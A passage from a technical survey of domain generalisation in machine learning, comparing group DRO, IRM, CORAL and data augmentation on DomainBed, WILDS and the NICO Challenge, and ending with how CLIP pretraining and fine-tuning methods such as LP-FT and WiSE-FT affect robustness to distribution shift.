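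Matching can also keep the wrong features. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), methods like DANN often align spurious attributes such as background, gender or colour, because they compare whole distributions regardless of what the features mean. The paper tested methods on three datasets with spurious correlations and very little unlabelled data from the test domain. Most did poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper proposes a rival method, but its explanation is consistent with the matching objective, which does not distinguish an animal's shape from its background.

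### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_f\,\max_g\,R_g(f)$$

The usual algorithm gives each group a weight. After each training step, it multiplies the weight by $e^{\eta R_g}$, where $R_g$ is the group's loss and η is a small constant, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. Groups with high losses therefore count for more in later steps. A group can be a whole domain or a combination of label and attribute, such as cows on sand.

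Whether group DRO helps depends largely on the choice of groups. If a few cows on sand form their own group, ERM can ignore them, but group DRO increases their weight until relying on grass no longer lowers the weighted error. If the groups are two countries where most cows stand on grass, relying on grass works in both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, under standard conditions, a solution that minimises the largest error across domains is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the domains' errors. In the regression problem, minimising any weighted average of the two domains' errors gives $X_2$ a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95, so group DRO learns almost the same model as ERM.

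### DomainBed

The first version of DomainBed, from July 2020, covered nine methods and 45,900 models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later enlarged it to 14 methods and 58,000 models. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, with oracle selection for comparison.

| Method | First version, training-domain validation | Enlarged version, training-domain validation | Enlarged version, leave-one-domain-out | Enlarged version, oracle |
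|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method improved on ERM's average by more than one point under any selection procedure, and that no improvement was statistically significant. Their table contradicts the one-point claim, because CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out selection. They repeated the study only three times, so a significance test could easily miss a gain of that size. They advise practitioners to use ERM or CORAL.

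With training-domain validation, nearly all methods score about 52% on Colored MNIST and 98% on a set of rotated digits, so including these datasets shrinks the average differences between methods. On the five datasets of real pictures in the enlarged version, CORAL beats ERM on every one, by 1.3 points on average. IRM and group DRO trail ERM mostly because of DomainNet, where they scored 35.7% and 33.7% in the first version, compared with 41.2% for ERM. Without DomainNet, ERM, IRM and group DRO average 71.3%, 71.1% and 70.9%.

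Several features of the experiment make a near tie likely. Most of the methods have a setting that turns them into ERM, such as λ = 0, so tuning can reduce them to ERM when the penalty does harm. ERM was also stronger than in earlier work, which often used a smaller network. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy on the real pictures by about five points, several times CORAL's lead.

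Such details can noticeably change published results. The best earlier result on PACS was 87.8%, achieved with representation self-challenging. In DomainBed the same method scored 85.2%, slightly below ERM at 85.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this doesn't refute the earlier work, since some methods might beat ERM with better implementations. They add that a negative result holds only for the setting that produced it.

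### WILDS and SubpopBench

Koh and colleagues tested three of these methods on the more realistic shifts in WILDS. These are results for four of its datasets:

| Dataset and measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, macro F1 on new cameras | 31.0% | 32.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| Tissue slides, accuracy on a new hospital | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
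| Online comments, accuracy on the worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

On the first three datasets, CORAL was the only method to score higher than ERM, and it did so only on the camera traps, by less than two points. IRM scored half as high as ERM on the camera traps. The hospital results vary by six to eight points between training runs, so the order of the methods in that row means little.

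Group DRO's 14-point gain on the comments is much larger, and the method suits the task. The training data include harmless comments that mention each identity, and group DRO can give those comments more weight. Because this is a subpopulation shift, the method also doesn't have to generalise to a new domain.

*Change is Hard* (2023), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, introduced SubpopBench to study this kind of shift. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The methods improved on ERM when an attribute such as the background was spuriously correlated with the label, or when some classes were rare. They brought little benefit when an attribute was merely rare, or when a group was missing from the training data. Competition test data from a new hospital or camera are closest to the missing-group case.

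### The multimodal benchmark of 2026

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether later methods had overtaken ERM for models that combine several kinds of signal. They trained 7,402 networks, each with ERM or one of eight specialised methods, to recognise actions in video with sound, diagnose faults in motors from vibration and noise, or judge sentiment in recorded speech. They ran each method with its default settings and in ten random trials, and chose among these runs by training-domain validation.

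One of the methods, JAT, applies DANN's gradient reversal to each signal separately and to the signals combined. The last column is for a model trained on data from the test domain.

| Task and shift | ERM | JAT | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, in a new kitchen | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions, by people, animals or cartoon figures | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
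| Motor faults, under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, in a new dataset | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues are too harsh on some methods when they describe the gains over ERM as marginal and write that ERM often matches or beats recent methods. MOOSA, JAT and CMRF beat ERM in all ten of the study's averages for training on several domains, which count each combination of video, sound and motion separately. JAT's lead ranges from 0.5 to 4.1 points, and MOOSA's eight-point lead on motor faults would decide most contests.

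The study is weaker evidence for invariance than for specialised training in general. MOOSA's largest gains come from extra training tasks, such as predicting one signal from another and reassembling shuffled pieces, which do not directly make features alike across domains. The best method for each benchmark task is the one with the highest of eight test scores, so part of its lead may be luck. MBCD, the best method in new kitchens, came last on motor faults, below ERM.

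### Why invariance is hard to learn

IRM needs enough training domains to identify the unstable features. In the regression problem, each domain adds one equation that a solution must satisfy to have zero penalty. With a single domain, the ERM solution already satisfies it, because rescaling its output cannot lower its loss. With two domains, only solutions that put no weight on $X_2$ satisfy both equations. A network has far more than two features, and *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that for linear models with m domains, the solutions form a set whose dimension is higher than the number of features minus m. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that in a linear setting, IRM can fail unless there are more training domains than spurious features. Otherwise, a model can use spurious features, satisfy IRM's condition and still have a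 lower training loss than the invariant model. For non-linear models, the paper shows that a solution can appear invariant on the training data but behave like ERM on sufficiently different data.

Most contests offer only a few domains, and adding more of the same kind may not help. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested this on the coloured digits. When the researchers added a training domain in which colour predicted the label in the usual direction, the baseline methods still did far worse on the reversed domain than on the others. Adding a domain with the opposite direction nearly closed the gap, but that domain also resembled the test domain.

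Accuracy on the motor data also depended on varied training. When Dong and colleagues trained on three operating conditions and tested on the fourth, the nine methods scored between 71% and 84%. When they trained on only one of those three, every method scored between 2% and 18% on the same test condition.

IRM is also hard to optimise. A more obvious penalty would be the distance between the shared classifier and the best classifier for each domain, but in the regression problem this distance jumps at the invariant solution and approaches zero as the features depend more and more on $X_2$. The gradient penalty avoids the jump, but it can have several local minima and is weak near the solution. A large network can also make this penalty small by memorising the training labels, because once the loss is close to zero in every domain, so is the gradient, whatever features the network used.

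Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split the error of methods that train for invariance into components to find where they fail. On the coloured digits, most methods made the features invariant across the training domains but not on the unseen one. On the tissue slides, greater invariance came with features that were less useful for the new hospital.

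Ordinary training may also already learn features that these methods are meant to add. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took networks trained in the ordinary way and retrained only the last layer, on a small set of examples without the spurious correlation. One of their tasks was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appear against water. The retrained networks matched or beat specialised methods on the worst group. ERM had therefore learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds, but had given the backgrounds too much weight. Retraining the last layer still requires examples that break the correlation, such as waterbirds on land, and an entrant may not have any from the test domain.

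### Whether the benchmarks are to blame

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues defend invariance training by criticising the benchmarks used to evaluate it. They argue that ERM does well on popular benchmarks because their shifts don't make spurious correlations harmful.

For example, suppose an animal's shape gives the right label for 75% of photographs everywhere, while the background gives it for 90% of the training photographs. When the two disagree, ERM follows the background. If the background is right for 80% of the test photographs, ERM scores 80% and an invariant model, which uses only shape, scores 75%. ERM still does better, even though the correlation it relies on is weaker than in training. The invariant model scores higher only if the background is right for less than 75% of the test photographs.

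Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. They show that these conditions eliminate accuracy on the line, the pattern in which better in-distribution accuracy reliably brings better OOD accuracy. A benchmark that shows this pattern therefore cannot reward a model for dropping spurious features. Most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they examined have this defect. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of what such tests can miss. A model trained to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it would be least reliable for undiagnosed patients.

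This is a good objection to one reading of DomainBed. A near tie with ordinary training on datasets where shortcuts still work doesn't show that IRM or group DRO can't remove shortcuts. The gains on online comments, and SubpopBench's gains under spurious correlations, are what we would expect if the objection is right.

A better test set helps these methods only partly, because entrants can't identify the invariant model from data in which the shortcut works. Relying on colour severely reduces test accuracy on Colored MNIST, yet IRM beats ERM there by a wide margin only with oracle selection. Even with a favourable dataset, the advantage can be small. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that on one version of the coloured digits with 500 training images, IRM scored 72.0%, ERM 69.0% and a model trained on grey images 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were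 91.0%, 90.0% and 93.0%. In both cases, IRM's lead over ERM was about as large as the variation between runs.

The tissue-slide results don't support the defence either. In-distribution accuracy on the slides is a poor predictor of accuracy on the new hospital, but none of the three methods beat ERM in WILDS. This is weak evidence, though, because results varied widely between runs.

A benchmark that cannot detect shortcuts may still judge a model's usefulness correctly. If the background remains right for 80% of photographs at the sites where people will use the model, the model that relies on it is more accurate. Someone who cares most about the rare site where the background is misleading needs a different test. *Invariant Risk Minimization* targets that worst case, whereas DomainBed averages over test domains, so IRM's average score partly measures something IRM was not designed to improve.

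Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic, and Stanford HAI reports that they also advise researchers to reconsider how they select models. A contest meant to reward invariance needs to apply both recommendations. The organiser needs a test domain in which the shortcut is less reliable than the stable feature, and a separate labelled validation domain with the same property, so that entrants can legitimately recognise a model that has dropped the shortcut.

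## Data augmentation

With data augmentation, the entrant decides in advance which features the network should ignore, whereas methods that train for invariance learn this from the training domains. The entrant randomly changes the training images in ways that don't affect the correct label. For example, a network trained on bright, dark and bluish versions of a zebra image, all labelled "zebra", learns to give little weight to brightness and tint.

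If T is a collection of random changes and t is one of them, training minimises the average loss over the changed examples:

$$\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\ell\big(f(t(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\big]$$

When this loss is low, the network gives the right answer for most augmented versions of each training image. This helps in a new domain to the extent that the new images resemble those augmented versions. For example, randomly darkening the training images prepares a network for photographs taken at dusk, but not for photographs of animals taken from above.

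A well-chosen augmentation can stop a model from relying on a misleading feature. In Colored MNIST, if the entrant recolours every digit at random, colour agrees with the label only half the time, while shape still agrees 75% of the time, so a model trained in the ordinary way learns to use shape. Removing colour altogether has a similar effect. But the entrant has to know that colour is misleading, because in other tasks, such as telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, the same recolouring would remove information the model needs.

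### Crops, colour changes and mixtures

The most common augmentations crop an image at random, flip it or alter its colours. RandAugment automates the choice by picking N operations for each image from a list that includes rotation, shearing and contrast changes, and applying them with strength M. In *SimpleDG*, Lv, Lin and colleagues (2022) report that accuracy in unfamiliar settings rose when they added operations to the list and raised N and M above their defaults of 2 and 10.

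Mixup blends two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$, and their labels, in the same proportion λ:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

If mixup blends a cat photograph with a dog photograph, giving the cat photograph a weight of λ = 0.7, a pixel with brightness 200 in the first and 100 in the second becomes 170. The label becomes 70% cat and 30% dog, so the loss is −0.7 ln p(cat) − 0.3 ln p(dog). Predicting 90% cat and 10% dog gives a loss of 0.76, while predicting 70% cat and 30% dog gives 0.61, the lowest possible. Mixup therefore discourages overconfidence and makes predictions change gradually between training images. It doesn't target any particular shift, since it blends the backgrounds along with the animals.

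The software draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α is small, most draws are close to 0 or 1, so one image usually dominates the blend. Lv and colleagues chose a large α to get more even blends. CutMix, a variant, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers.

AugMix blends several versions of the same image, so the label stays as it was. It passes the image through, say, three short chains of random operations, which gives versions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. It then averages them with random weights $w_k$ that add up to one, and mixes the result with the original in a random proportion m:

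$$\tilde x=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{k=1}^{3}w_k\,x_k$$

The blend keeps the result varied but recognisable. The full method also adds a penalty when the network's predictions differ between the original and its altered versions.

### Swapping Fourier amplitudes

Another way to vary an image's style is to borrow the style of a second image. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. The amplitudes of the low-frequency waves largely determine an image's overall brightness, colour and contrast, and the phases determine where the outlines are. Fourier domain adaptation has four steps:

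1. Transform both images.
2. Replace the low-frequency amplitudes of the first image with those of the second.
3. Keep all the phases of the first image.
4. Transform back, and keep the first image's label.

For example, one two-pixel image might have brightnesses of 10 and 30, and a second might have 100 and 140. For two pixels, the transform is their sum and their difference. The first image has a sum of 40 and a difference of −20, and the second has a sum of 240. Combining the second image's sum with the first image's difference gives brightnesses of 110 and 130. The result is as bright overall as the second image but keeps the first image's step of 20 between pixels.

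The idea that low frequencies carry style is only a rule of thumb, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume nearly the reverse in *Decoupled Mixup for Generalized Visual Recognition*. They treat the low frequencies as the useful part of an image and mix them in proportion to the labels, and they suppress the high frequencies as distracting texture. In a second version, they separate the foreground from the background, then mix the foregrounds in proportion to the labels and the backgrounds at random.

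### Targeted augmentation

Randomising the backgrounds of camera-trap images may stop networks from linking a particular clearing with the species that lives there, but it also removes information about habitat, which helps to identify an animal even at a new camera. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the features that vary between domains into those that help to predict the label in new domains and those that don't. A targeted augmentation randomises only the unhelpful ones.

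One augmentation for camera-trap images cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty picture from another camera that has photographed the same species. This changes the location but keeps the habitat plausible. Pasting the animal onto any background would also break the link between species and habitat, while flips and crops leave the animal in its original location.

Their analysis of a linear model shows why this can reduce the number of training domains needed. Without augmentation, the model needs enough domains to learn which of all the varying features to rely on. With a targeted augmentation, the number of domains needed depends mainly on how many of those features are useful, which may be far fewer than the total.

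They tested the approach on two WILDS datasets and a collection of bird recordings:

| Task and measure | Targeted change | Best other method tested | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, macro F1 on new cameras | New background from a camera that has seen the species | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Tissue slides, accuracy on a new hospital | Altered stain colours | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Bird calls, macro F1 at new recording sites | New background noise from a similar habitat | 31.8% | 37.8% |

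The 15-point gain on the slides is far larger than any gain from the invariance methods there, but it depended on knowing that hospitals' slides differ mainly in staining. For the camera traps, the method needs an outline of each animal and records of which species each camera has seen. An entrant who guesses wrongly about the shift can't expect gains of this size.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2023) also tried to match the shift. They won the image classification track of the 2022 contest on OOD-CV, the set of photographs with one unusual property each. In *1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Image Classification Track*, they describe pasting objects onto unrelated backgrounds to imitate unusual contexts. They also adapted their model to the test images, so we can't credit their win to augmentation alone.

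### The 2022 NICO Challenge

The NICO Challenge is a better case for judging augmentation because it banned pretrained weights and outside data. Pretraining would have made the results hard to interpret. CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images from the web, correctly classifies 87.6% of NICO++ photographs on average over six settings without any training on them, according to *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble* (2025). *NeurIPS’22 Cross-Domain MetaDL Challenge* describes pretrained networks as critical in a contest that allowed them, on learning new image tasks from few examples.

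Zhang and colleagues count 178 teams and more than 4,000 submissions to the public test. The contest had two tracks. In the first, every category of object occurred in the same settings, and entrants knew the setting of each training photograph. They trained networks on photographs from six settings (autumn, rock, dim, grass, outdoor and water), and the organisers kept four others for testing. In the second track, categories had their own settings and entrants had no setting labels, so a network could more easily learn to recognise a category by its background.

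The first track had 88,866 training photographs in 60 categories, 13,907 public test photographs and 35,920 private ones. The score was accuracy, counting only the model's first answer. To make sure that nobody had used pretrained weights, the organisers retrained the models of the top ten teams themselves and scored them on the private data, as Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) explain in *NICO Challenge*. Lv and colleagues list the final results, shown here with each team's place on the public test in brackets:

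| Final place | Track 1 team | Accuracy | Track 2 team | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MCPRL-TeamSpirit (1) | 75.7% | vtddggg (2) | 81.2% |
| 2 | megvii-biometrics (2) | 74.7% | megvii-biometrics (4) | 78.8% |
| 3 | DCD404 (6) | 74.1% | PingPingPang (1) | 76.3% |
| 4 | mcislab840 (3) | 73.9% | Jarvis-Tencent-KAUST (5) | 74.4% |
| 5 | MiaoMiao (4) | 71.7% | PoER (8) | 67.2% |

The winner of the first track had scored 88.2% on the public test, so its accuracy fell by more than 12 points. In the second track, PingPingPang fell from 84.6% to 76.3%, while vtddggg lost only about three points. The private photographs may have been harder, and teams may have tuned their entries to the public ones. Lv and colleagues, who were second in both tracks as megvii-biometrics, call their method stable. Their rank was stable, but their accuracy in the first track fell by 13 points.

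The entries with published descriptions combine random colour and shape changes with some form of mixup, enlarge the images and average several networks. None relies mainly on invariance. Huanran Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bootstrap Generalization Ability from Loss Landscape Perspective*, report third place in the first track "without using any domain invariant methods".

Two teams tested such methods and rejected them. Lv and colleagues trained on four settings and tested on autumn and outdoor photographs, using their own augmentations throughout. Ordinary training scored 70.1%, and seven specialised methods scored between 68.3% and 69.5%. *Bag of Tricks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning entry in the first track. Adding CORAL lowered its accuracy by 1.0 point, and adding StableNet lowered it by 1.2. The organisers, however,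 list both methods among the effective ones in their own benchmark results on NICO++. The results may disagree because strong augmentation had already supplied what these methods would add, but neither team tested that.

The winners also used the setting labels to train the network to predict the setting as well as the object. This lowered accuracy, probably because it made the network focus more on the background. Training the network to also sort the photographs into plants, animals, vehicles and other objects worked better, since its worst mistakes had been between these categories, such as mistaking a bicycle for a horse.

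### How much of the gain came from augmentation

Both leading teams in the first track published their system's accuracy after each addition. The table groups these additions by type and gives the gains in percentage points on the public test.

| Step | Chen and colleagues (first) | Lv and colleagues (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 56.6% | 81.2% |
| Mixup and its variants | +12.2 | +1.7 |
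| RandAugment | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| Fourier style swap | not used | +1.0 |
| Larger or varying image sizes | +10.3 | +0.4 |
| Longer training | +2.8 | no separate figure |
| Also predicting the broad type of object | +1.0 | not used |
| Test-time augmentation | +1.6 | not used |
| Averaging several networks | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| Final accuracy | 88.2% | 87.9% |

Training-time augmentation accounts for 14.6 of the winners' 31.6 points and 4.4 of the runners-up's 6.6. It is the largest contribution in both entries, but its size is very uncertain. Mixing images added seven times as many points in one entry as in the other, and a likely reason is that the two started from different accuracies. A weak network makes many mistakes that almost any improvement can correct, so whatever a team adds first tends to look most valuable.

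The categories also overlap. The winners changed the image size every five passes through the data, between 320 and 448 pixels at first and between 512 and 768 later. This gave the network more detail, but it also showed each object at several scales, which is effectively augmentation. Lv and colleagues found that with weak augmentation, training and test accuracy soon stopped rising, and that stronger augmentation made a longer schedule worthwhile. The winners' 2.8-point gain from longer training may therefore be partly due to augmentation.

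The experiments by Liu and colleagues, who came fourth in the second track, illustrate how easily other changes can pass for augmentation gains. They trained a network on one track's photographs and tested it on the other's. These are the two sets of results:

| Training method | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| Mixup | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| CutMix | 88.0% | 77.3% |
| Their foreground version alone | 87.8% | 81.6% |
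| Their frequency version alone | 88.3% | 80.5% |
| Both versions, with images enlarged in stages | 90.0% | 84.7% |

On their own, the new versions are at most about a point better than the best older method. Accuracy rises clearly only in the last row, where the images are also larger, so it's impossible to tell from this experiment how much the more elaborate mixing contributed. The gain also varies between networks. On the public test for the second track, the whole method added 5.9 points to this network but only 0.7 to DenseNet-121.

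None of these experiments shows that augmentation specifically reduces the effect of the shift. The teams added their improvements one at a time on the public test and did not report in-distribution accuracy at each step, so the same changes may have raised in-distribution accuracy as well, which is plausible with so few training photographs. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) reviews contests that also forbid pretraining and, in image classification, supply only 50 photographs per category. Successful entries there also relied on heavy augmentation and combined many networks, although those contests weren't designed to test generalisation to a new domain.

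### When augmentation fails

Augmentation can remove the object that the label describes. Some NICO photographs show a tiny animal in a wide landscape, and a random crop may contain only the landscape. The network then trains on an empty field labelled "sheep", an association it should avoid learning. The winners suspected that blurring had a similar effect on small objects. Neither blurring nor erasing random patches improved their public score, and the erasing may have damaged images that CutMix and mixup had already altered. Lv and colleagues, however, found that blurring helped as one of many operations in RandAugment. Whether an augmentation is harmful depends on its strength and on what else the team applies.

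Changes inside the network can fail more badly. MixStyle mixes the mean and variance of the network's internal features between images, on the theory that these carry style. Liu and colleagues scored 58.7% and 64.0% with MixStyle, compared with 85.4% and 78.5% without it. They attribute the drop to training from scratch, because a new network's features don't yet separate style from content. But in tests by Lv and colleagues, MixStyle scored less than two points below ordinary training, so a poor setting or an implementation fault could also explain the drop.

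Using another model to choose what to replace doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Rank2Replace* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to rank the parts of an image's representation, and then replaces some of them. On 30 test photographs from each of two NICO++ splits, ranking alone gave error rates of 30.0% and 28.9%, and adding replacement raised both to 33.3%. Each increase amounts to about one photograph, so the results provide no evidence of a benefit and only very weak evidence of harm.

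AugMix and similar methods can make a network much better at recognising noisy or blurred photographs, because their altered images resemble those corruptions. But a new collection of photographs may differ in viewpoint, background and choice of objects, which these methods barely change. Taori and colleagues compared their 204 classifiers on synthetic and natural shifts and found that robustness to one often transferred little or not at all to the other. A team preparing for new hospitals or cameras should therefore test its augmentations on a held-out hospital or camera, even if it has good results on ImageNet-C.

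Changes that preserve the label are much harder to find for text and molecules. Deleting a word from "not a bad film" can reverse its meaning. Translating a review into another language and back usually keeps the meaning, but it changes only the wording, not the topic or the kind of reviewer. Few shifts in text are easy to isolate, but entrants can make targeted changes when the misleading feature is a known word. For example, they can replace "Muslim" with "Christian" in a harmless comment and keep the label, so that the mention of a religion no longer predicts toxicity.

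Replacing an atom in a molecule produces a different compound, which may have a different toxicity or effect on a protein. Chemists can write the same molecule as many strings of symbols, and training on several of them is safe because the compound doesn't change. But this only teaches a model to ignore the notation, not to handle the change in chemistry when a contest tests on a new family of molecules.

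## Pretraining and fine-tuning

An entrant who augments images has to guess how the test data will differ from the training data. Broad pretraining reduces this guesswork, because hundreds of millions of web images already include night scenes, sketches and odd angles. The entrant then fine-tunes the pretrained network, which means training it further on the contest's labelled data.

Pretraining can raise OOD accuracy if one set of features is useful in both the training and test domains and pretraining has found features close to these (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*). Pretraining is more likely to find such features if its data cover both domains.

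### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions. It has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which turn an image and a text into vectors that can be compared. For a batch of B images $I_i$ with captions $T_i$, training minimises a contrastive loss:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(I_i)\cdot g(T_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(I_i)\cdot g(T_j)}}+\log\frac{e^{f(I_i)\cdot g(T_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(I_j)\cdot g(T_i)}}\right]$$

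The first term is small when an image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when a caption is closer to its own image than to the other images. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of an ocelot", and picks the one closest to the photograph. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

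Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of similar photographs, while CLIP loses about 6. CLIP also had high effective robustness (OOD accuracy above what in-distribution accuracy predicts) on sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions. No earlier technique had achieved this consistently.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

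| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Earlier studies that trained on random subsets | Accuracy changed, but effective robustness didn't |
| Captions during training | The same 463,622 ImageNet photographs, with either their original Flickr text or class labels | Both kinds of model lay on roughly the same line |
| Wording of the captions at test time | Over a hundred experiments with different wordings | Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would |
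| Contrastive loss | Several contrastive methods, using only ImageNet images | Little or no effective robustness |
| Source of the images | About 15 million Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet | Higher effective robustness |

In the last test, a CLIP model trained on the Flickr photographs and captions scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on shifted test sets. The researchers then pretrained a network on the same photographs without the text, and trained it as an ordinary classifier on 1.7 million of them, which they labelled by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, with similar effective robustness. Captions helped mainly by making varied training data easier to collect.

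These experiments are good evidence that captions are not the direct cause, but weaker evidence that diversity is. Fang and colleagues compared a few image collections that differ in many ways, and did not vary diversity on its own. Most of their models were also far less accurate than OpenAI's, which scored 76% on ImageNet. A simpler explanation is that web collections already contain the sketches and paintings used in the tests. Yu and colleagues list such leakage among the problems in OOD testing.

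Later models also suggest that captions aren't essential. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues found similar patterns in ALIGN and BASIC, two other models trained on captioned images, and in a network pretrained on the JFT-300M image collection without captions. More recently, the winners of a contest to classify dividing cells used DINOv3, a network pretrained on images alone.

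### How fine-tuning damages robustness

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet. The last row is for a remedy, described below, that averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
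| Only the last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Averaged weights | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning all layers raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost ten points but lowered average accuracy on the shifted test sets by almost five. Among the shifted sets, accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but fell by 12 points on ImageNet-A.

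In-distribution validation doesn't reliably show how much accuracy a model loses under distribution shift. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. An entrant who chooses settings by ordinary validation could easily pick the learning rate that does worse under shift.

Kumar and colleagues explain the damage with a simple linear network. In their example, the right answer is $2x_1+2x_2$, but $x_2$ is always zero in the training data and varies only in the test data. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, $x_1+x_2$, and the last layer, or head, multiplies it by a number $v$.

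If only the head is trained, v becomes 2 and the model is right everywhere. If v starts at zero and all the weights are trained together in very small steps, the feature's weight on $x_1$ rises from 1 to 1.6 and v rises to 1.25. The training error disappears because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. But the feature's weight on $x_2$ is still 1, because no training example had a non-zero $x_2$. The model therefore computes $2x_1+1.25x_2$ and underestimates the effect of $x_2$ in the test. Fine-tuning has changed the feature only in the directions that the training data cover.

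### Training the last layer first

The example suggests a remedy, linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT):

1. Freeze the pretrained layers and train only a new last layer.
2. Unfreeze all the layers and continue training from there.

In the example, step 1 sets v to 2. The training error is then zero, so step 2 changes nothing, including the feature. On real data, the head still makes errors after step 1, but the other layers need to change less to correct them.

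Kumar and colleagues tested this with several pretrained networks, using six training sets and ten shifted test sets:

| Method | Mean in-distribution accuracy | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Training only the last layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The largest gain was on DomainNet, where the networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 55.5% and LP-FT 80.7%. On satellite images, networks trained on North America and tested on Africa and Europe scored 32.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 36.8% with LP-FT.

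Stopping fine-tuning early is not an adequate substitute. Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen using the OOD test labels, fine-tuning all layers averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the last layer. On a set of animal photographs, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images more than those of OOD images, as the theory predicts, but only by about 13%. LP-FT moved both less than a tenth as much.

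Training only the last layer did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the two test sets that closely resemble their training sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. Ordinary fine-tuning can also do better when the pretrained features are poor, because it can improve them.

### Averaging the weights before and after

The averaging method in the earlier table is WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ stands for all the weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_1$ for all the weights after it, the final weights are:

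$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

1. Save a copy of the pretrained model, including a head that can already classify. For CLIP, the vectors of the class captions serve as the head.
2. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
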